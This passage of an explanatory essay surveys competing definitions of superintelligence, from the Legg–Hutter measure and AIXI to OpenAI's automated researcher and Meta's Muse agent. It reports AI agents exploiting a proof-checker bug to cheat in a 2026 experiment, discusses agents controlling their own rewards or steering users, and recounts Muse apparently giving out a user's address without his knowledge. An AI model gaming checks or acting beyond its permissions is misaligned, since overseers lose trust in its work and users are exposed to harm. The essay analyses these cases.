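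3. It calculates the total future reward it can expect from each possible action, averaged over all the programs, and takes the action with the highest total.

Because AIXI plans for total reward, it sometimes gives up immediate reward to learn. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round and stays with it, and another that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2 per round, before it finds a way to earn 1. After 100 rounds, the explorer has 36 points and the other agent has about 90, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to about 900. AIXI explores only while the information it gains is likely to increase its total reward.

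No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI if both use the same reference machine. Another agent could still beat AIXI at a particular task, because Υ is a weighted average across environments.

Nobody can build AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a job would require ruling out every shorter program. Some of those would still be running no matter how long someone waited, and no general method can determine whether a running program will ever stop. AIXI also has to plan over every possible future, which Legg and Hutter say would be infeasible in practice even if K were known.

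Legg and Hutter suggested approximating the universal intelligence measure by testing an agent on a large random sample of programs and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a practical test was not straightforward. Engineers can also write programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power. According to Genewein and colleagues, the simplest of these programs need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power to improve at a steady rate.

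They still see a connection with present-day AI. Training a large model to predict internet text resembles a limited version of AIXI's prediction step, and the software that turns a model into an agent adds some of the planning. They take this as some reason to think that current methods could lead to superintelligence. They call the arguments incomplete and inconclusive, and concede that AIXI theory has not been the main source of recent progress.

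### A toy example

A simplified world has only three tasks, A, B and C. A specialist earns the full reward of 1 on A and nothing on the others, while a generalist earns 0.6 on all three. The shortest descriptions of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 3 bits long on the first reference machine, and 1, 3 and 4 bits long on the second. Real descriptions would be much longer, but the arithmetic works the same way.

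| | Task A | Task B | Task C | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First machine: weights** | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | |
| Specialist | 0.5 × 1 | 0 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Generalist | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.25 × 0.6 | 0.125 × 0.6 | **0.525** |
| **Second machine: weights** | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | |
| Specialist | 0.5 × 1 | 0 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Generalist | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.125 × 0.6 | 0.0625 × 0.6 | **0.4125** |

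The generalist is more intelligent on the first machine and the specialist on the second, although neither the agents nor their rewards have changed. The only difference is that the second machine needs one more bit to describe tasks B and C.

For many purposes, the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose computer can run another's programs using a translator program, so switching machines changes K by at most the translator's length. In pure sequence prediction, the switch adds at most a fixed number of mistakes, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. The guarantee is much weaker for intelligence scores because K is in the exponent of each task's weight. A translator of only 20 bits could change the relative weight of two tasks by a factor of a million.

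Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that changing the machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that without a restriction like this, the effect can be arbitrarily large.

The proof starts with any fixed behaviour that a computer could carry out, such as doing nothing. It then constructs a reference machine that gives most of the starting probability to a world where everything is normal while the agent does nothing, but any other action reduces its reward to zero forever. An AIXI built on this machine will do nothing as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so, and it therefore never finds out that the punishment isn't real.

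Leike and Hutter used this construction to show that some versions of AIXI score close to the minimum when a different machine sets the weights. They also showed that any computable behaviour, even doing nothing, can score close to the maximum if a suitable machine sets them, and concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective". They considered the machines in their proofs unnatural. A good definition of a natural machine would rule such cases out, but nobody had found one. Requiring a machine to have a short translator to some standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard.

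### Advantages and limits of digital minds

Genewein and colleagues have reasons to think that AI will not stop near the human level, even without a reliable way to score superintelligence. An AI system is a program, and most of its advantages follow from that. Its owners can run it faster on better hardware, pause it or move it to another computer. They can also copy it with everything it has learned, so training one expert produces as many experts as the hardware can run. Copies can share experience by pooling their records or even the changes training makes to their internal numbers. Current models can take in several books within seconds, and they have memorised large parts of the internet.

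These advantages increase with computing power. The authors estimate that better chips, higher spending and more efficient software together multiply the effective supply of computing power by about ten each year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3 is about 11, which they round down). To show how useful copying AI systems might be, they cite a finding that keeping up the usual rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. If AI systems could do the researchers' work, a little over a year of growth in computing power would be enough to run 18 times as many systems.

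That calculation covers only the thinking. The extra researchers would still need to run experiments, and a thousand copies of one model may all have the same idea. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much identical systems can gain from working together, since human groups owe much of their success to their members' different skills. They also cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, abstract models of the world partly because they can communicate so little at a time. A machine that can exchange enormous amounts of data might not need such models, and so might not develop them.

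Physics sets other limits. Information cannot travel faster than light, computation uses energy, and building things takes time and materials. No computer can simulate the weather, a living body or an economy precisely enough to replace every experiment, and many of those experiments have to run in real time. Measurements are never perfectly precise, so some events will remain unpredictable. Some problems would also take more computation than any machine could perform. For example, Genewein and colleagues expect that even a superintelligence could not play provably perfect chess, because it would have to search too many possible games.

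Chess engines don't play perfectly, but their approximations are good enough to beat every human. Nobody can say in general how good an approximation to a hard problem might be without finding it and trying it. We therefore can't tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could restore the pre-industrial climate or simulate a whole human brain.

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. Developers could continue scaling up computing power, models and training data. This is the only route with a historical record long enough to extrapolate from, although suitable data may run out and the returns may diminish. Researchers could discover new kinds of algorithm, which is almost impossible to forecast. Large numbers of AGI systems could work together, like a company or a market, and become superintelligent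 as a group even if no single member was. AI could also speed up AI research, as in Good's argument, but nobody knows whether that process would accelerate or die out.

### Whether all computable tasks matter

Most tasks in the Legg–Hutter measure would interest nobody, and the tasks people care about tend to have long descriptions. Suppose the shortest description of chess on some machine is 1,000 bits. Its weight is then 2^(−1000), a decimal that begins with about 300 zeros. A million jobs of similar complexity would add practically nothing to the total. An agent could master every human profession and barely raise its score, except where the same abilities helped with much simpler tasks. Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

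*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. AIXI starts out knowing nothing about Earth, so nobody would want to ride in a car it controlled. Google's driving software would be much safer, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues reply that the fair comparison is with an AIXI given the same training data. A specialised program might still win on a particular set of tests, but they say AIXI would eventually overtake it as the range of tests grew.

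The preference for simple tasks is also open to question. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the effort to link intelligence with good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as the justification for giving simple tasks more weight. Without that justification, this weighting is one of many possible choices.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that critics could limit the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. A strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI. A less drastic option is to give those tasks more weight, possibly by choosing a different reference machine. That choice, which Leike and Hutter showed to be arbitrary, would then build human interests into the measure. This may be sensible, but somebody would have to decide which interests to include, and the measure would lose its main attraction,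 its independence from people. Genewein and colleagues say in any case that they do not use the score literally, so their comparison with a team of experts has to be justified without it.

### Which people a superintelligence has to beat

Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that people vary enormously, and that "human-level" might refer to the best person at a task, a random person or an average.

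Genewein and colleagues avoid much of this vagueness by describing their human team in detail. But the team is imaginary, so no system can be tested against it directly. The standard is also fixed at 2010, so it falls further behind what living people can do as their tools improve. A large company with the AI tools of 2026 might already outperform the 2010 team on many problems. A future system could meet the definition in full and still be no better than a well-equipped human organisation of its own day. The rejected "human obsolescence" definition handles this better, because it compares the system with people who have access to the best tools available, including the system itself.

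The authors accept that they have not provided a practical test. A direct test would need thousands of experts to work for years on each of many problems. Chess engines can play one another once no human can challenge them, but general ability has no equivalent contest. The authors even doubt that people would recognise a superintelligence if they used it only for everyday jobs.

### What the formula takes for granted

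The Legg–Hutter measure assumes that something outside the agent provides its rewards. The rules do this in a game, but the physical world has no built-in scoring. Legg and Hutter conceded that if an agent had complete control over its own rewards, the framework would become meaningless, because the perfect agent could give itself the maximum. They compared this to a person taking drugs. They wrote that a more accurate framework would have a separate system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly.

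An agent can earn a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage, even when it does not control the reward directly. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference, where a program checked the proofs. When the work got difficult, one agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no way to stop the cheats. A measure that only added up the checker's verdicts would have rated the cheats as the better mathematicians.

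The formula also describes agents more naturally than tools. To score a system that only answers questions, it must treat each answer as an action that earns a reward. Genewein and colleagues argue that the comparison with agents is more than a formality, because a system whose goal was to make accurate predictions could do better by influencing its users to ask questions with more predictable answers. Even so, they think a superintelligence would not strictly have to be an autonomous agent.

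The formula does not include the cost of computing either. Fletcher and Khan consider this a weakness and contrast it with AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter had already rejected that kind of definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument about what "intelligence" means, but it is less useful to a company that has to pay for computing.

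The formula does reward learning. AIXI starts with no knowledge of any particular environment and has to learn about each one as it goes, so Genewein and colleagues compare it to a way of designing and training models rather than to a finished model. The AI researcher François Chollet, as summarised by Fletcher and Khan, defines intelligence solely as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, because a developer can achieve high performance on known tasks with enough data. By his standard, a system could outperform every expert in nearly every field and still not be especially intelligent if it had needed huge amounts of data to learn each one.

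## Superintelligence as a learner or researcher that works on its own

Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, shares Chollet's emphasis on learning. In the November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he asked Dwarkesh Patel to imagine "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go". It would know very little at first, and its owners would send it to work as a programmer or a doctor, where it would learn the job by trial and error. Sutskever agreed with Patel's description of the system as a mind that can *learn* every job in the economy, rather than one that can already do them all.

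OpenAI's charter describes a finished system that already outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Wiggers (2025), in *OpenAI is turning its attention to 'superintelligence'*, reports that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft also define AGI as AI systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. The system Sutskever compares to a 15-year-old would meet neither definition when it started work, but might meet both a few years later.

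He thinks the usual idea of AGI is the wrong goal. A human is not an AGI by that standard, because any one person lacks a huge amount of knowledge. People have a foundation of skills and rely on continual learning, which means gaining lasting new skills from experience. Most current models do their lasting learning before release. After that, they can use new information from a conversation or saved notes, but their weights stay the same.

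### Why Sutskever thinks people learn better

Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and he thinks AI models are an even more extreme case of the first. This might explain a failure he had noticed in the models of 2025. They could do well on hard tests, but when a user asked them to fix a bug, they could introduce a second bug, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

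Sutskever argues that people's ability to learn mathematics and programming points to some better general method of learning, which a machine could also use. Evolution may largely explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but none of them wrote software. The argument is suggestive, though evolution may also have helped people learn to program by giving them general skills such as language and planning. Sutskever also allows that human neurons may do more computing than researchers assume, which would make the method harder to copy.

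He told Patel that he had many opinions about what the method is but could not discuss them, so outsiders cannot judge them. He expected the current approach to "go some distance and then peter out", and forecast that a system that learns as well as a person and then becomes superhuman was 5 to 20 years away.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disagrees with Sutskever about the current approach to building a good learner. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way as companies train on ever larger computers. Pachocki strongly expects that recent progress could continue until AI systems increasingly drive their own development. Progress in 2026 has so far given little support to Sutskever's forecast of a stall.

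### What happens when the copies compare notes

Patel suggested that such a learner could become superintelligent without redesigning itself the way Good's machine would. Its owner would put copies to work in every job. The owner would then combine what each copy had learned from its job in one model, which is impossible with human minds.

Sutskever did not say whether he expected the merging to work. He replied that wide use of fast learners could bring very rapid economic growth, though its speed was hard to predict because "the world is just really big" and parts of it move slowly. He also expected diminishing returns from running many literal copies of himself.

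Sutskever expects the learners to specialise. One company might use a great deal of computing power and experience to become excellent at litigation, and a rival would rather enter another field than repeat all that learning. Patel objected that the first company to have such a learner could assign a copy to every job. Sutskever called this a valid argument but said he had a strong intuition that events would go differently. If he is right, a system that could learn anything might in practice give us many narrow experts, and a test of what it can already do would not measure the breadth of what it could learn.

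### Safe Superintelligence's straight shot

When Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, he said it would build no products on the way to superintelligence, a plan the company calls a "straight shot". According to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*, he compared the safety he had in mind to nuclear safety rather than to the content moderation that internet companies call "trust and safety".

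The main reason to do research without selling products is to escape competition. A company with customers has to keep up with its rivals, which forces it into difficult trade-offs, whereas one without products can keep working until it is ready. Having no products also saves money. Sutskever said in 2025 that his company had raised $3 billion, much less than its competitors, but that they had to spend much of theirs on serving users, sales staff and product features. Patel pointed out that, by public estimates, OpenAI was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that OpenAI divided its computing among many more projects, and that a company trying something different does not need the largest computer to show that its approach works.

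He gave two reasons why he might abandon the plan. Superintelligence could take a long time to build, and there is value in letting people see powerful AI at work. He had come to give the second reason more weight over the previous year. He thought most people, including most who work on AI, could not really imagine systems much more powerful than the ones they use, and that reading an essay about such a system was no substitute for seeing it. He now put more importance on releasing AI "incrementally and in advance". He added that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release.

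Patel had a stronger argument for early release. Aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he could not think of a technology that engineers had made safe mainly by thinking ahead. This argument is especially strong for Sutskever's learner because, if it picks up its skills on the job, no test before release can cover everything it will later be able to do.

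Safe Superintelligence has grown in 2026 but has shown the public nothing. On 27 July NVIDIA (2026) announced an investment in the company and a supply of NVIDIA's newest chips that would increase the company's computing power about tenfold. Sutskever said the company had "research that is worthy of scaling up". The announcement still called the company a "straight-shot" lab, so he had not publicly given up the plan.

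In late August, Gavin Baker, an investor in Safe Superintelligence (SSI), predicted a launch within days. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that the model could update its internal numbers while reading a document, a form of continual learning. By 25 November the company had released no model, product or paper, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). That forecast put the chance of any release before the end of the year at 3 percent. The most likely single outcome, at 40 percent, was no release until the end of 2028.

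The company's secrecy is hard to interpret. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a sceptical commentary, guesses that the company has no excellent ideas that its larger rivals lack, and that secrecy conveniently hides this. NVIDIA says it invested after getting rare access to the research, which is some evidence against that guess, but NVIDIA also sells the company chips, so it is hardly neutral.

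### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has products and hundreds of millions of users, but it also wants to build a system that makes discoveries. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) lists three goals for the company: build an automated AI researcher, speed up the economy and scientific progress while sharing the gains widely, and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Pachocki later wrote that he considered the first by far the most urgent.

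OpenAI set two goals for automating research. The first was to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, which it did. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki are more cautious about that date, writing that AI systems "may" by then do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research together with its staff. AI systems could do that much of the research while people still chose every project.

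The larger ambition is a system that takes on big projects with limited supervision, from forming hypotheses to running experiments and writing up the results. Pachocki described it this way in October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. By March 2026 he was speaking of "a whole research lab in a data center" whose systems would work indefinitely and as coherently as people do, according to a summary of Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

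At the October event Pachocki also defined superintelligence as systems smarter than humans across a large number of critical actions, and thought it might be less than a decade away. This standard is much looser than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", and it doesn't specify how many actions are enough or who decides which are critical. A jagged system that is brilliant at AI research and computer security but poor at much else could qualify. In *An Alien Mind* Pachocki supports this approach with the practical argument that an AI system can become very useful or very dangerous by exceeding enough human abilities, even if it doesn't exceed all of them.

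OpenAI's choice of which abilities to develop follows from this. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could improve its models at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but gives priority to automating AI research and alignment. The company expects to need help from AI systems to solve alignment quickly enough, as its disbanded superalignment team did. The difficulty is that people would be relying on an AI researcher to make AI trustworthy before they knew whether to trust the researcher. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Pachocki says he is not recommending a great acceleration of research, but he thinks the field is already heading that way and OpenAI has to follow to stay at the frontier. He also calls for slowdowns and international coordination.

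### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, imagines something close to Pachocki's laboratory but with every field of research in it. In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) he avoided the term "AGI" and wrote of "powerful AI", which he summed up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". It would have these properties:

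- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing.
- It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet.
- It can take on tasks that last hours, days or weeks and do them by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would.
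- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and could design new equipment for itself.
- Its owners can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work separately or together, perhaps with some of them specially trained for particular tasks.

The first property belongs to the view of superintelligence as expertise, since these geniuses are already educated when they start. The other properties describe how the geniuses work, and Amodei's predictions depend on those properties. He expected such a system to run experiments and direct research as well as analyse data that biologists gave it, and so to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is a speed-up of about ten times, far less than millions of fast copies might suggest. He kept his estimate that low because cells grow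 at their own pace, clinical trials take time, and people and institutions change slowly.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei kept this definition almost unchanged but asked what a national security adviser should worry about if a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appeared somewhere in the world. One worry was what those people would want. In 2024 he had mostly asked what the geniuses could do for people, and had assumed they would work on the tasks people gave them.

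### Discoveries that stay novel and learnable

None of these accounts defines precisely what it means to keep discovering things. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes and colleagues define a system as open-ended for an observer if the things it produces, such as designs, proofs or strategies, remain both novel and learnable to that observer.

The observer sees everything the system produces up to time *t*, then predicts what it will produce at a later time *T*. The expected error of that prediction is ℓ(*t*, *T*).

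- **Novelty:** for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later time *T*′ for which ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). An observer who stops watching will find the later outputs more and more surprising.
- **Learnability:** for any *T* and any earlier *t*, there is a time *t*′ between them for which ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). An observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next.

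For example, an engineer who has seen ten of a system's bridge designs might predict the 20th with an error of 3 and the 40th with an error of 5, which means the designs are becoming more surprising. If the engineer's error on the 40th falls to 2 after studying 30 designs, the designs are also learnable. A machine that prints the same bridge forever fails the novelty test, while one that prints random lines fails on learnability because studying old noise doesn't help predict new noise.

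The definition of open-endedness separates a system that makes discoveries from one that only holds knowledge, however much, such as a perfect encyclopaedia. Hughes and colleagues point out that the definition becomes objective once researchers fix the observer, so they can prove theorems about it and test it in experiments.

Observers can disagree about whether a system is open-ended. AlphaZero produces a series of ever stronger game players as it trains. An all-knowing observer can predict how often each one would win against its own perfect play, so it never finds any of them novel. An average human Go player finds them novel early on but eventually can't learn from them, because their style becomes too strange to imitate. An expert can keep learning for longer. A system therefore stays open-ended only while its observers can learn from it.

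A superintelligent system whose discoveries no human expert can follow would therefore stop being open-ended to people, just when it might be most capable. The paper considers letting a system act as its own observer but leaves this open, along with whether all reasonable observers would agree about the same system.

The definition of open-endedness also does not require the outputs to be true, useful or superhuman, so someone still has to decide which discoveries matter. A program that invents ever more elaborate board games could satisfy the definition, and so might a child whose drawings keep surprising a parent. The paper's title claims only that open-endedness is essential for superhuman intelligence, and much else may be essential too.

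### From answering questions to running the research

A system asked to "find out how to make this model learn from fewer examples" is more autonomous the more of the work it takes over. OpenAI classifies what its agents do using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the study, building the code and data, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results.

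A tool might write the code for an experiment that a researcher had designed, and the researcher would run it and decide what to try next. An automated intern could write the code from the same design, run the experiment for several days and report back. An automated researcher would also form the hypotheses. It would break the request into smaller questions, run an experiment on each, drop those that led nowhere and add new ones, perhaps for weeks. Like the doctor's agent, it would decide much that the request left open.

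A superintelligence of this kind would also gather its own evidence. A model that answers from its training can leave every action to its user, but a learner has to try things and see what happens. A person could carry out each trial for it, but most of the speed would be lost. Sutskever's trainee doctor would have to see patients, under supervision at first, and would learn partly from its mistakes. On this view, the system becomes capable partly by acting on its own, whereas an expert system can be very capable before anyone lets it act.

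At OpenAI, agents already do some of the work in the later phases of research. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent's day. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Their influence was probably greater than that fraction, since a decision that redirects a month of work may take one sentence. However, OpenAI also reports that people still set its priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

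### Whether a fast learner knows what is worth pursuing

That division of labour suggests the objection that a system might learn any skill quickly and still be bad at choosing what to learn. It could spend months on easy, unimportant questions, and learning faster would only let it answer more of them.

Sutskever gave the example of a patient who lost all emotion through brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. The commentary on the interview includes reasonable doubts about the details, since the injury may have damaged more than emotion. There is also evidence from AI. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones, and it is very hard to measure whether someone has chosen a good question.

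Research makes this worse because results arrive late and can mislead. Sutskever told Patel that when an experiment contradicts an idea, the idea may be wrong or the program may have a bug. He decides whether to continue partly by a sense of beauty, simplicity and inspiration from the brain. Some researchers relied on such a sense to keep working on neural networks for years before the results were good. Presumably many others, whom we hear less about, relied on it to keep working on ideas that never succeeded.

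The best reply is that this kind of judgement is a skill, so a good enough learner could acquire it. In reinforcement learning, a "value function" estimates how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing knows before the game ends that something went wrong. In the same way, a system that recognised after a thousand steps that a line of research was unpromising could learn from that immediately and avoid similar ones. Patel pointed out that researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek had found that it may be hard to learn the value of half-finished work. Sutskever answered that it might be difficult, but that deep learning could do it. He thinks human emotions may be a simple and very robust value function that evolution provided.

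This is a good reply as far as choosing *promising* questions goes. An automated laboratory could draw on the results of many more projects than any scientist sees in a lifetime, with a record of which early signs preceded success. It would learn most slowly about projects that take decades to produce results, which include some of the most important.

More experiments can show a system which research into ageing is likely to work, but not how much that research is worth to people, or how much of a country's money should go to it instead of to schools. Altman and Pachocki would leave such decisions to people, whose key long-term role, they write, "will be deciding what is worth doing". Sutskever would build at least some of the answer into the first superintelligences by making them care about all sentient life. Patel objected that most sentient beings might eventually be AIs, so a system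 with this aim could give humans very little weight. Sutskever conceded that this aim might not be the best criterion, and said it would also help to find a way to cap the power of the strongest systems.

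## Superintelligence as a personal assistant

Meta would let each user decide what is worth doing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set out the plan in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, and defended it at length in an August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*. He wants everyone to have their own superintelligent system to talk to, which would help them pursue their own aims.

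The letter describes a superintelligence that "knows us deeply" and helps its users with their goals, such as making something, having an adventure or being a better friend. Zuckerberg expected people to use it mainly through devices such as glasses, which can pick up what the wearer sees and hears. He said unnamed rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output". This contrast is weaker now that OpenAI also promises everyone a "personal AGI".

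The assistant in the essay is an agent that would work "24/7 on your behalf" on a user's health, career, finances, relationships and home. Zuckerberg writes that his own agent already monitors his sleep and gives him feedback while he trains. Every weekend it plans a recipe for him and his daughter, orders the ingredients and offers suggestions as they bake. He expects superintelligence to contribute most through invention, because a person can ask only so many questions in a day but could benefit from any number of discoveries.

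Meta released an agent called Muse in September 2026 as a first step. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent can fill in forms, negotiate a lower bill and keep working after its user closes the app.

### The argument for billions of superintelligences

Zuckerberg also thinks that giving everyone a superintelligence is the safest thing to do with the technology. His reasoning in the essay runs as follows:

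1. People have different values and would make different trade-offs on important issues.
2. No technology can serve opposing values at once, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others.
3. If one person, company, government or AI held all the power of superintelligence, everyone else would be worse off.
4. If everyone has a superintelligence, people with competing interests will check one another, as they do in markets and democracies.
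5. Companies should therefore distribute superintelligence as widely as possible.

The second step holds for a system that makes every decision for everyone, but a single system could leave most decisions to people and enforce only a few rules that nearly everybody accepts, much as a court serves two sides that want opposite things. Zuckerberg also needs some common rules, since he accepts "legal and safety boundaries" on what agents may do for their users.

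Even some of his critics accept the third step. Petter Bae Brandtzaeg, a professor of media innovation at the University of Oslo, agrees that a single centralised superintelligence would be dangerous. But his *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (2026) argues that equal access to an agent would not give people equal power, because a handful of companies would still control the data centres and decide how the agents behave. According to Shimabukuro (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has long wanted AI to be widely distributed, similarly replied that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself.

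Zuckerberg has some answers to this. Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for new models, and he promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see a user's information. Daly, a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, points out in the critique *The Future is for Everyone Meta* that Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's votes and therefore the choice of directors. Meta's open models are a better answer, because Meta can't easily take back a model that someone has already downloaded. On the day of the essay, it released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. But people who want the most powerful agents would probably still depend on a large company's computers.

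### Lawyers, hackers and viruses

Zuckerberg tests the fourth step with a thought experiment about a superintelligent lawyer. If only one person had such a lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, he argues, the courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side often has more skill and money. The argument is persuasive where the problem is a lack of legal help, as when a tenant without a lawyer faces a landlord with a good one.

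Daly replies that courts have crowded schedules, and that two tireless machines could overwhelm each other with motions and demands for documents. The result might be "automated attrition" instead of justice. Judges could limit filings to avoid this, but then the fairness would come partly from the court's rules.

The thought experiment also assumes that the lawyers are equally good. Meta plans to offer free versions to billions of people and to auction extra computing power. A rich litigant could then still buy more legal work than a poor one.

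Zuckerberg makes the same argument about cybersecurity. One person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would find and repair the weaknesses in their own systems. Daly objects that attackers choose the time and the target, while defenders have to protect everything all the time.

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 computer systems, and each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of withstanding an attack. The chance that all of them hold is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 percent, so an attacker who tries them all will probably get into at least one. If better AI raises each system's chance to 99.999 percent, the chance that they all hold rises to about 99 percent. Defenders can therefore win, but only if the repairs reach every system, because one forgotten server could undo most of the benefit.

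Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he argues, defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources", with more computing power and sometimes more advanced models. He also wants AI companies to give the government unfinished versions of new models, so that engineers can repair critical systems early. These precautions are sensible, but they depend on deliberately unequal access, and someone has to decide who counts as a defender.

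The argument is weakest in biology. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within days, but a new vaccine needs trials and factories, so giving everyone a superintelligent biologist would not make everyone immune. Casey Newton, a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, complains in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* that Zuckerberg never explains how his approach would handle irreversible harm, such as an engineered pandemic.

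Zuckerberg proposes controlling dangerous materials, approving treatments faster and changing strategy if examples of harm begin to appear. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it comes from a time when making them required expertise that few people had. A superintelligent assistant could give that expertise to anyone. Daly calls waiting for examples "a terrible standard" for rare but catastrophic events, which seems right when the first example could kill millions of people.

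### Why the assistant is more than a tool

Zuckerberg repeatedly calls superintelligence a "tool". Licklider and Engelbart also wanted computers to serve people's own aims, but in their plans a person stayed closely involved in the work. Meta's assistant would act continuously and make many decisions that nobody reviews, so it would be an agent, even though it works for its user.

The personal assistant would be nearly as broad as a general superintelligence, since it is supposed to help with almost everything in a person's life. Its level of ability is much less clear. Zuckerberg writes of superintelligence "beyond human capacity", but Daly finds that Zuckerberg uses the word more than fifty times without defining it or saying how to measure it. Daly adds that monitoring sleep and planning recipes do not require superhuman ability.

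Zuckerberg's argument about who should have superintelligence depends on how far the technology exceeds human ability. Courts might adapt to AI lawyers slightly better than the best human ones, yet have no defence against a system that could outwit every judge and legislator.

The assistant has a lot of autonomy, within limits that its user can change. Muse runs on its own computer in Meta's cloud, and a separate system called Sentinel controls its access to the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Sensitive actions need approval, while low-risk ones that the user has already authorised go ahead. Meta's executives worry that people who have to approve every small step will start approving by reflex.

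Even a careful user approves only a small part of what the agent decides. Meta launched Muse in Britain in November, and GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that each purchase there needs separate approval, even if the shopper has saved a payment method. A shopper can ask for a gift, close the app and approve the payment later. By then Muse has chosen where to look and which options to reject. It keeps a complete record, but few people are likely to read all of it when buying a gift.

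These smaller decisions can matter more than the payment. Matt Robb, a user, had Muse handle an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. By his account, it agreed a price, gave the buyer his address and arranged a pickup, and he found out only after the buyer had come to his building and waited. A Meta employee replied that in similar cases the company had consistently found that Muse followed instructions and asked for permission properly. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) concludes that it is unclear whether Muse exceeded its permissions. If Muse stayed within them, Robb had not realised what he had allowed it to do.

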